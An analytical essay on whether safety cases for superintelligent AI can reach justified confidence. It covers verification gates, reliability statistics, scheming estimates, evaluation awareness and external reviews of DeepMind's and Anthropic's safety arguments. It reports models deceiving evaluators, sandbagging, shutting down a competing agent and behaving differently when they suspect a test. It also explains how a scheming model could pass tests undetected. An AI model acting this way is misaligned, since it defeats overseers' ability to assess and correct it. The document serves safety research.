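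The gate can keep the total risk down by becoming stricter with each update. If it allows a 0.05% chance of error on the first update, 0.025% on the second and half as much each time after that, the total never exceeds 0.1%. Wu and colleagues prove that if the allowed chances have a finite sum, the chance of ever accepting a bad update is no greater than that sum. The updates needn't be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. But each test must remain valid given everything that has happened before it.

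Stricter tests need more evidence. In Wu and colleagues' formula for how many observations are enough, the main term is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the allowed error. If the allowed error halves with each update, this logarithm rises from 7.6 at the first update to about 700 at the thousandth. Halving is stricter than necessary. If the gate instead divides the same 0.1% budget in proportion to 1/(k(k + 1)), where k is the number of the update, the logarithm reaches only about 21 at the thousandth update. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, likewise find that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far an agent can reliably improve its harness.

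Wu and colleagues tested their method on a small numerical problem in 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds each. In 76.5% of the sequences, a gate that used only a quick screening test accepted at least one update that was not an improvement. Their gate never did, but it needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that confirmed each update at a constant 5% error level also accepted no such updates, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons than theirs.

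In practice, limiting the risk of bad updates can leave a system with almost no updates. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several gates, over 900 rounds each, on language-model agents that edited their own harnesses. Two of the gates limited the chance of accepting even one bad update; one accepted no updates and the other accepted three. A gate that accepted every update with a higher validation score did improve the agents, but on average 45.59% of the updates it accepted were not improvements.

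Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts, and it reduced the average share to 2.78%. This compromise is sensible for ordinary performance, but not for a system that a single bad update could make catastrophic. The settings also counted losses of up to 10 percentage points per update as acceptable. Such losses can accumulate when each new version passes as not much worse than the last. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software, where this problem is called "bio-creep".

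Wu and colleagues' guarantee concerns the average score on a stated evaluation. An update can raise that average while making a rare disaster more likely, so the guarantee doesn't bound catastrophic losses either.

### When limiting risk also limits progress

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (March 2026), Scrivens asked whether a gate could limit total risk forever and still let a system keep improving. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth update if that update is unsafe, and uₙ the chance that it accepts the update if that update is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δₙ to be finite and the sum of the uₙ to be infinite. A gate with a constant error rate fails the first requirement, even if it is fairly accurate. In synthetic tests in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for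 AI Safety Gates* (2026), the best classifier in the easiest setting accepted 86.4% of safe updates but also 18.5% of unsafe ones.

The gate sees only certain features of an update, and safe and unsafe updates can look alike. Scrivens proves that in this case

uₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

for some power β between 0 and 1. The constant C is larger when the two kinds of update are easier to tell apart. As the gate reduces the risk δₙ towards zero, it must therefore reject more and more safe updates as well.

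Whether this eventually stops progress depends on β and on how fast the risk falls. If δₙ = 1/n² and β = 1/2, the bound on uₙ is C/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the bound doesn't rule out endless useful updates. With the same δₙ and β = 3/4, the bound is C/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, so the system can expect only finitely many useful updates.

| Risk allowed at step n | Is total risk finite? | Does the bound force useful acceptances to be finite? |
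|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | No |
| 1/n² | Yes | Only if β > 1/2 |
| 1/n^p, with p > 1 | Yes | Only if β > 1/p |
| 1/(n ln² n), from n = 2 | Yes | No, for any β < 1 |
| Halved at each step | Yes | Yes, for any β > 0 |

Scrivens's theorem includes a condition equivalent to β > 1/p, so it is correct for the schedules it covers. The condition holds, for example, if the features of safe and unsafe updates follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, because β can then be as close to 1 as needed. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem does not cover the 1/(n ln² n) schedule. An appendix extends the result to cases where the mix of updates changes over time and states it for every schedule with finite total risk, but the inequality it uses grows with the number of steps. That version needs the same condition on β.

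Another of Scrivens's theorems applies to every schedule over a fixed number of updates. Suppose the bell curves are one standard deviation apart and the δₙ add up to 1 over a million updates. Even if every proposed update is safe, the best possible gate would accept only about 87 of the million on average.

These limits assume that the gate gets no more evidence about later updates than about earlier ones. If it can run more tests on each successive update, safe and unsafe updates become easier to tell apart, and the gate can become stricter without rejecting more safe updates. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for gates that can't keep increasing their evidence. If the evidence for an update is never more than C times as likely as it would be for a useless update, the expected number of acceptances is at most C times the error budget. This holds for every schedule with a finite sum.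 The limit means little in practice, however, because C can be as large as 2^512 when the gate makes 512 two-outcome observations per update.

Scrivens's solution is a gate that verifies safety geometrically. Suppose someone has proved that a robot controller always keeps at least a distance m from obstacles. Suppose also that changing its parameters by a distance d never moves the robot's path by more than L × d. Any controller whose parameters are within m/L of the original is then safe too. The gate measures this distance and accepts only updates within that range, so it never accepts an unsafe one, and it keeps accepting a fixed share of small random changes.

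Scrivens takes this as evidence that verification can succeed where classification must fail. But the distance gate also sorts updates into two classes, and it succeeds because it has better information. It reads the parameters directly, and no controller within the range it accepts is unsafe, so the assumption that safe and unsafe updates look alike fails there. A classifier given the distance as a feature could do equally well.

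The distance gate doesn't allow unlimited improvement either. It can accept infinitely many updates, but all of them must stay close to the original system. Scrivens calculates that the safe range allows about 12 training steps in a two-layer toy transformer and about 2 in a transformer with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the test on GPT-2, an early language model, "safe" meant only that the model had become no more than twice as bad at predicting text, by a standard measure. Scrivens estimated L from random trials and multiplied it by five as a precaution, so the guarantee of zero risk depends on that figure being high enough. To go beyond the safe range, a developer would have to prove that a new starting point is safe.

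## How much confidence test records and earlier systems can give

A developer who can't prove that a system is safe can still try to show that a catastrophe is improbable. This gives up the certainty premise, as most safety engineers would, and allows unsafe alternatives to remain if they are unlikely enough. Engineers worked out in the early 1990s that testing can establish moderate reliability, but not the extreme reliability that catastrophic risks call for, unless the assessor has good reasons for confidence before the tests begin.

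### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. By convention, testers set the upper limit on p at the value where a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit is

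p ≈ 3/n

If a thousand trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A limit of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. For n such trials, the limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. Raising the confidence to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more trials, while lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many. If one of the trials fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

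Three million trials are feasible for an AI system. If each trial takes an agent an hour, 10,000 copies can finish them in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. But if people use the system constantly, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand failures over a billion tasks. If any of those failures could be catastrophic, the developer needs a far lower rate.

Aviation has had this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10^10 hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. The wait is shorter for systems that act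 rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is only 1.3 years.

Finding and fixing faults isn't a faster way to reach the target. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

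### Where prior confidence comes in

The 3/n rule gives a limit on the failure rate, but not the probability that the system is safe. For that, an assessor needs Bayesian statistics, which combines the test record with what the assessor believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who knows nothing about a program and has watched it run without failure for a time t₀. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

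t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To be 99.9% confident that it will get through the next year, an observer would need to have seen it run for 999 years without failing.

Strong prior beliefs would reduce the amount of testing needed, but they need evidence too. A developer might point to a good record with earlier products. If the same method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe products, the next one still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

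Later researchers asked what an assessor can claim from only a few defensible prior beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers every probability distribution that fits those beliefs and reports the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares this with a standard calculation that treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For 99% confidence that the software would handle its next 46 demands, the standard calculation required 4,602 demands without failure, while the conservative one required 46,861. Under some prior beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

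The conservative method gives much higher confidence if the software may contain no faults. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in advance that it has none and assumes nothing about the other 10%. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, a clean record of any length then justifies at least 97.4% confidence that the software will handle the same number of further demands without failure. The observer who starts with no knowledge gets only 50%.

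Such prior confidence has to come from something other than test results. Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011) argue that proofs and careful development support the claim that software has no faults, rather than any particular failure rate. 90% confidence may be reasonable for a small kernel with a machine-checked proof, but it is hard to see what could justify it for a large trained network. Littlewood and Strigini also stress that they never proposed a numerical limit for all software, because how much an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence.

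### Assumptions behind the numbers

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer generates a million test prompts from 1,000 templates, and the model's behaviour depends only on the template. The developer then has only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate is three in a thousand instead of three in a million. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. Correlation also matters in deployment, because a limit on the average failure rate doesn't distinguish a thousand scattered errors, which may be tolerable, from a thousand copies of one system making the same harmful choice on the same day, which may not be.

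The calculation also assumes that test inputs are as varied and as difficult as those in use. When conditions change, an assessor can still use part of the old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, model a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter can count 1,000 clean winter scenarios as about 120 clean summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The car stays the same, which makes this an easier case than replacing one AI model with a more capable one.

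The 3/n limit also depends on the system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Developers can't take this for granted, because models now often recognise tests. If a system reacts to signs of a test, as one of Santos-Grueiro's grid agents did, the limit holds only while those signs are present.

Testers must also notice failures when they happen. If they catch only one failure in ten, a clean record of n trials supports a limit of about 30/n, not 3/n. For a superintelligent system, nobody may know what fraction they catch, because the system could cause harm in ways that they don't understand. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that confidence then depended on whether the simulator and the procedure for judging the results were trustworthy. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing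 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated what a probabilistic safety case would require for AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His target is a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over the developer's lifetime. If such systems arrived within four years, he thinks the chance that any company could meet this target would be below 20%.

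One of Greenblatt's main reasons is scheming, in which an AI hides goals that its developers did not intend and waits for a chance to pursue them. Even if the architecture made scheming less likely, experiments on deliberately misaligned models were reassuring, and the system behaved well, he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. He gives only about a 15% chance that the evidence will turn out so well.

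Lowering the probability of scheming from 3% to 0.25% takes further evidence. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the system were not scheming than if it were. The odds of scheming start at 3 to 97, or about 0.0309, and need to fall to 0.25 to 99.75, or about 0.0025. Dividing the first by the second gives a required likelihood ratio of about 12 to 1. Greenblatt gives 13 to 1, but the difference has no practical importance.

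The starting probability makes a much larger difference, as does the target:

| Probability of scheming before the further evidence | Ratio needed for 0.25% | Ratio needed for 1% | Ratio needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 3 to 1 | Target already met | Target already met |
| 3% | 12 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Target already met |
| 10% | 44 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 20% | 100 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
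| 50% | 399 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

Greenblatt acknowledges that estimates of scheming depend heavily on such starting points. He expects that other respected safety researchers could not confidently rule out scheming either, even if they were two to four times more optimistic. But someone four times as optimistic about the 3% would start at 0.75% and need a ratio of only 3 to 1. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same safety case succeeds, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

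A ratio of 12 to 1 seems small, and ordinary tests could supply it if schemers sometimes gave themselves away. Suppose a scheming system would slip up in one test in a thousand, independently each time, and an honest one never would. About 2,500 clean tests would then give that ratio. If the schemer recognises every test and never slips, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many tests it passes. The strength of the evidence therefore depends much more on the chance of a slip than on the number of tests, and a more capable system would probably slip less often.

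The developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop a schemer from causing a catastrophe. If the probability of scheming stays at 3%, those safeguards could fail in no more than one case in twelve. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that such measures can't reduce the risk even tenfold at a cost a competitive company could bear. The one-in-twelve limit is also generous, because it assigns the whole 0.25% risk budget to scheming, when that budget must also cover other dangers, such as a foreign government stealing the model or an insider using it to seize power.

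Greenblatt also distinguishes between a system that is probably safe and one that people can know to be safe. Suppose 80 of 100 possible superintelligent systems are safe, but a developer can't tell which. Whichever system the developer builds has a 20% chance of being unsafe, so none of the 80 safe systems would get a safety case that met the target. If the developer could reliably identify the 80, each of them could get one.

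A safety case also has to persuade people who didn't gather the evidence. Greenblatt points out that an expert might become convinced that a system is safe after months of study, yet be unable to write down an argument that others could audit. A missing safety case therefore doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Likewise, a system may turn out to be harmless even if there was never enough evidence to justify releasing it.

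### Evidence from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe

Much of the evidence in a safety case for a superintelligent system would come from weaker systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such evidence won't be enough. Developers can learn from a weak system's failure and try again, but once a system is powerful enough that nobody can stop it, a failure leaves nobody to learn from it. So people eventually have to rely on methods they have tested only on systems too weak to take over.

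MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. One reason it gives is that many alignment problems don't appear until systems are powerful enough to be dangerous, so people will have to solve them on the "first critical try". Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. MIRI doesn't present the argument as a proof of impossibility, and Yudkowsky's earlier MIRI essay, *AGI Ruin*, says explicitly that it concerns what people are on course to solve in time, not what is impossible in principle.

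The philosopher Will MacAskill and others reply that capability will grow in steps small enough to learn from. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one year. That would be fast, but far short of a sudden jump to godlike abilities, which he takes seriously but thinks is less likely. At that pace, developers might have AI systems of roughly human ability to help them study and control each new model.

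MIRI expects larger jumps and points to Go, where AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. Critics discussing *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong answered that Go is unusual, and that AI took much longer to pass through the human range in chess, mathematics and programming. One participant estimated that three years of roughly human-level AI would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third. That would matter a great deal, but a risk that started at 3% would still be 1%.

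In the same discussion, Yudkowsky denied that slow progress solves the problem. He compared developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. The owner can study the dragon for years while it is small. But however long it takes to grow up, the owner must eventually trust that what worked on the small dragon will work on one that can burn the city down.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that the two situations differ but did not think this meant the methods would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. To show that a method won't carry over, one has to identify a difference that matters. Shlegeris thinks the ability to take over could be such a difference if the AI is working against its developers, since it would then have a reason to hide its intentions until it could succeed. If the AI isn't working against them,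 he sees much less reason to expect sudden failure.

Yudkowsky answered with an example in which two dozen things change between the weak systems and the dangerous ones. Developers see early signs of twelve of the changes and foresee another six, which leaves six that nobody has prepared for. The total risk depends on how likely each of those six is to cause a catastrophe, which neither side can measure. If the chances are independent and each is 10%, the total risk is about 47%. At 1% each, it is about 6%. To stay within Greenblatt's 0.25%, each would have to be around 0.04%. Shlegeris may therefore be right that the argument doesn't make disaster likely, but a developer still has no adequate safety case.

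Gradual progress helps least with scheming AI systems that can wait. Greenblatt describes a situation in which systems above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their scheming, but can't take over until they are much more capable. Researchers could then catch and study only the less able schemers. The more able ones would look just like honest systems through many small increases in capability, so a developer who saw no problems in that period would learn little from it. If successive models shared goals, an early one might leave the takeover to a later one. Greenblatt calls this example relatively pessimistic, though not implausible.

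Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Bensinger stresses that MIRI considers present work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, especially if AI systems help with the research and safeguards buy extra time. One reader asked in reply why anyone should be confident that it is sufficient. MacAskill's question is a fair challenge to a prediction of extinction, but a safety case has to justify confidence that the work is sufficient. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%. Although that figure covers the whole world rather than one system, it shows how far an optimistic forecast can fall short of the assurance Greenblatt has in mind. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another review of the book, similarly finds the book's main thesis unjustified but agrees that developers are not on track for justified confidence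 in the safety of powerful AI.

Help from earlier AI systems may not close the gap either. Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, it could add the equivalent of about six years of safety research before the first system that outperforms top experts. Five of those years would come from AI that speeds up research tenfold. Such AI might already be able to sabotage the work, so it would need its own safety case.

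Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar policy of small steps in 1993. In principle, engineers can reach very high reliability through small improvements if they leave each version in use long enough to collect a convincing record. They warned that this works only if the designers understand how the parts interact, because strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load onto another. Without that understanding, an assessor has only the count of past successes. By their formula, a developer would need 398 safe generations in a row to reduce the chance of failure in the next one to 0.25%.

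## What experiments and reviews of real safety cases show

Passing safety tests is weak evidence that a system is safe if it detects tests and behaves differently in them. Nobody has assessed a superintelligent system, but researchers have looked for both tendencies in current models. Outside reviewers have also examined the safety arguments that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made for their own models. Both companies relied heavily on their models' limited capabilities, and that argument weakens as models become more capable.

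### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure counts every case in which the model raised the possibility, even if it then dismissed the idea or behaved as it would have anyway.

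The 96% figure would be more informative alongside a measure of how often, in ordinary use, the model considers whether it is being tested. If that rate were also 96%, suspicion would be almost useless for distinguishing tests from real work, and the model's conduct in tests could be representative even if suspicion changed it. If the rate were only 5%, any change that suspicion caused would be common in tests and rare in ordinary use.

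In the second situation, most of a test record could become useless. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a failure, but in 960 of them the model suspects it is being tested. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3% if all the tests count, but about 7% if only the other 40 do. Even 7% may be too low, because the 40 scenarios that seemed real to the model were probably not typical of the dangers the developer wanted to test.

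Evaluators learn about these suspicions partly by reading a model's written reasoning. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. If the 96% figure later falls, that might therefore be only because models have stopped writing their suspicions down.

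More realistic tests would help, but developers have to keep improving them. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) describes an Anthropic measure that comes closer to behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that the readings connect this to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

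The score doesn't show what the model would have chosen if it had suspected nothing. Awareness could have made it more careful, more reckless or just more likely to mention the test. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect, both of which a safety case needs. The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measures, so comparing them doesn't show that the model acts on about half its suspicions.

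In 2026, Deckenbach and colleagues came closer to showing cause and effect by fine-tuning models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. As Großmann summarises the result, the fine-tuned models refused more of the harmful requests in safety benchmarks, so a model that knows about tests may score as safer than it is. The higher scores would be accurate if the models also refused more harmful requests from ordinary users, but would overstate their safety if the models refused more only when a prompt looked like a benchmark. Models could learn about evaluations without anyone intending it, since published papers describe many of them and developers train models on published text.

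A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. OpenAI studied how often models respect warnings in evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. Models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test or its scoring instead of the task) respected warnings *more* often in real use. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly due to what a model thinks the evaluation is testing. For example, a model that expects to be judged on persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

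An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The scores can still help a developer choose between two models, because models that scored better in the evaluation tended to do better in real use. But a ranking doesn't show that the better model is safe enough, which a safety case has to do.

More hopefully, a model that suspects a test whenever it meets an unusual opportunity to do harm will also suspect one when the opportunity is real, and may behave just as well. Anthropic encourages something like this by asking Claude to act as if the consequences may be real. But a model may also think harmful actions are permissible because it believes it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a security incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and Mythos 5 often decided on invalid grounds that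 the people it was attacking were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

Together, these findings support part of the indistinguishability premise. Current models often detect signs that they are being tested, and Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned language model switched policies in response to such a sign. None of them establishes that a released model is hiding serious misconduct in this way.

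A model could also hide an ability. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Inability arguments are especially vulnerable to sandbagging.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests on two claims. The first is that severe harm requires both top-human stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind cited published research and its own threat modelling to support this. The second is that the model lacks at least one of the two. The evidence for this comes from tests on simpler tasks that stand in for the real ones.

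Six reviewers spent about one day a week for three months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each, searched it for defeaters and criticised each other's work. The team also worked out four ways the model could cause severe harm, and built three counter-cases from the most promising alternative arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* credits DeepMind with being unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses.

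The reviewers' most damaging objection is that an AI may not need stealth to do serious harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need equal skill. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, and answered it with two accidents in which one bad change passed a company's ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

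The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* defines severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, and Knight Capital lost less than half that sum. Both examples are also accidents, whereas DeepMind's case is about a model that causes harm on purpose. Such a model would have to get a destructive change past reviewers who might be looking for one. This takes some skill at concealment, but the accidents make it doubtful that it always takes as much skill as the best humans have.

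The reviewers also considered harm that develops across generations of models. A model too weak to cause a disaster might still weaken the company's defences, which a more capable successor could then exploit. This could happen without any misalignment if staff relied too much on AI and stopped checking its work. A safety case for the first model could be correct about that model and still leave out how the model undermined the next safety case.

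The second branch depends on behavioural tests, which treat the model as a black box. The reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had that ability. The two people who did this found it a useful discipline, but their answers did not directly help the review.

How much a failed test shows about a model's abilities depends on whether the model was trying. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous stealth abilities. An incapable model would certainly fail the tests, and a capable one would deliberately fail half the time. After a failure, the chance that the model is capable falls only from 10% to about 5%. If a capable model would always fail on purpose, the chance stays at 10%. Stealth is hard to test for because the models that have the most of it are the best at hiding it.

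Models may also fail tests because testers don't know how to bring out their full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early example. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in a benchmark of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more.

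This is right for abilities near the limit of what testers can draw out, but less so when the margin is wide. If a model can't write a ten-line program even with every kind of help, nobody needs to worry that it will secretly rewrite an operating system, so inability arguments can be good ones for weak systems.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a broader argument about misalignment. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and makes eight main claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims are that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible harms. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" for hidden misalignment that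 affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

Four lines of evidence support the claim that no such misalignment went unnoticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic describes the misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line and "very unlikely" overall. Whether the four lines together justify the stronger conclusion depends on how far they overlap. Suppose each reduced the odds of hidden misalignment fourfold. Together they would reduce the odds 256-fold if they were independent, but perhaps little more than fourfold if they all depended on the same ability to recognise misalignment. Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes as a limitation of its assessment.

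METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

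METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If a company would conclude that the risk was low whether or not it was, its conclusion is not evidence of low risk. In that case, the agreement between METR and Anthropic depends on METR's own view of what the models could do.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. In November, METR published a review of another section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic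 had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. So even with good access, two organisations could disagree about whether a model had reached the point where the earlier argument for its safety no longer applies.

Anthropic's own assessments have become less reassuring over time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early one, in which Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be "very low but not negligible" and extended this judgment to future models within a stated scope. In February 2026 Anthropic said there was a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

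By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", after six months at the previous rating. The ITmedia news article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* links the change to behaviour in tests that Anthropic designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. Mythos 5 sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work, and in one shared environment it shut down a competing agent.

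### Whether anyone understands the safety case

The person who decides on deployment has to understand the safety argument, even if a reviewer has checked it for gaps. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a safety case no longer guarantees this understanding. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but companies now work under pressure to release quickly, and AI can produce a coherent document that no human has thought through. Anthropic's risk report, for instance, includes Claude's review of the assessment.

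One proposal is for decision-makers to write a short safety case about their own understanding. It covers the decision, how they have framed it, the system in its setting and the argument that the system is safe. For each of these, they have to show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters, and separate what they understand directly from what they have good reason to take on trust.

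The worked case is about RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. It wants to use an AI coding agent to write product code, and the danger is that the agent might be scheming. RobotCorp didn't build the underlying model, so its own safety case needs to include the developer's safety case as a component. Developers don't currently supply these safety cases to customers for this use, so the researchers used DeepMind's published case and its review instead.

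DeepMind's argument did not transfer easily. While working on the part about checking the agent's code, the researchers withdrew an inherited premise about oversight. They also had to deal with three objections to the claim that RobotCorp could take the agent down in time. The company might respond slowly after detecting a problem, and the agent's capabilities might grow during the period the claim covered. The agent's code might also already be in robots customers had bought, where switching off the agent would not remove it.

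The researchers found that asking what the decision-maker understood led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. This suggests the method is useful for design. But they played the roles themselves, and they devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't give them to anyone. The trial therefore doesn't show that the method can distinguish someone who understands a safety case from someone who only thinks they do.

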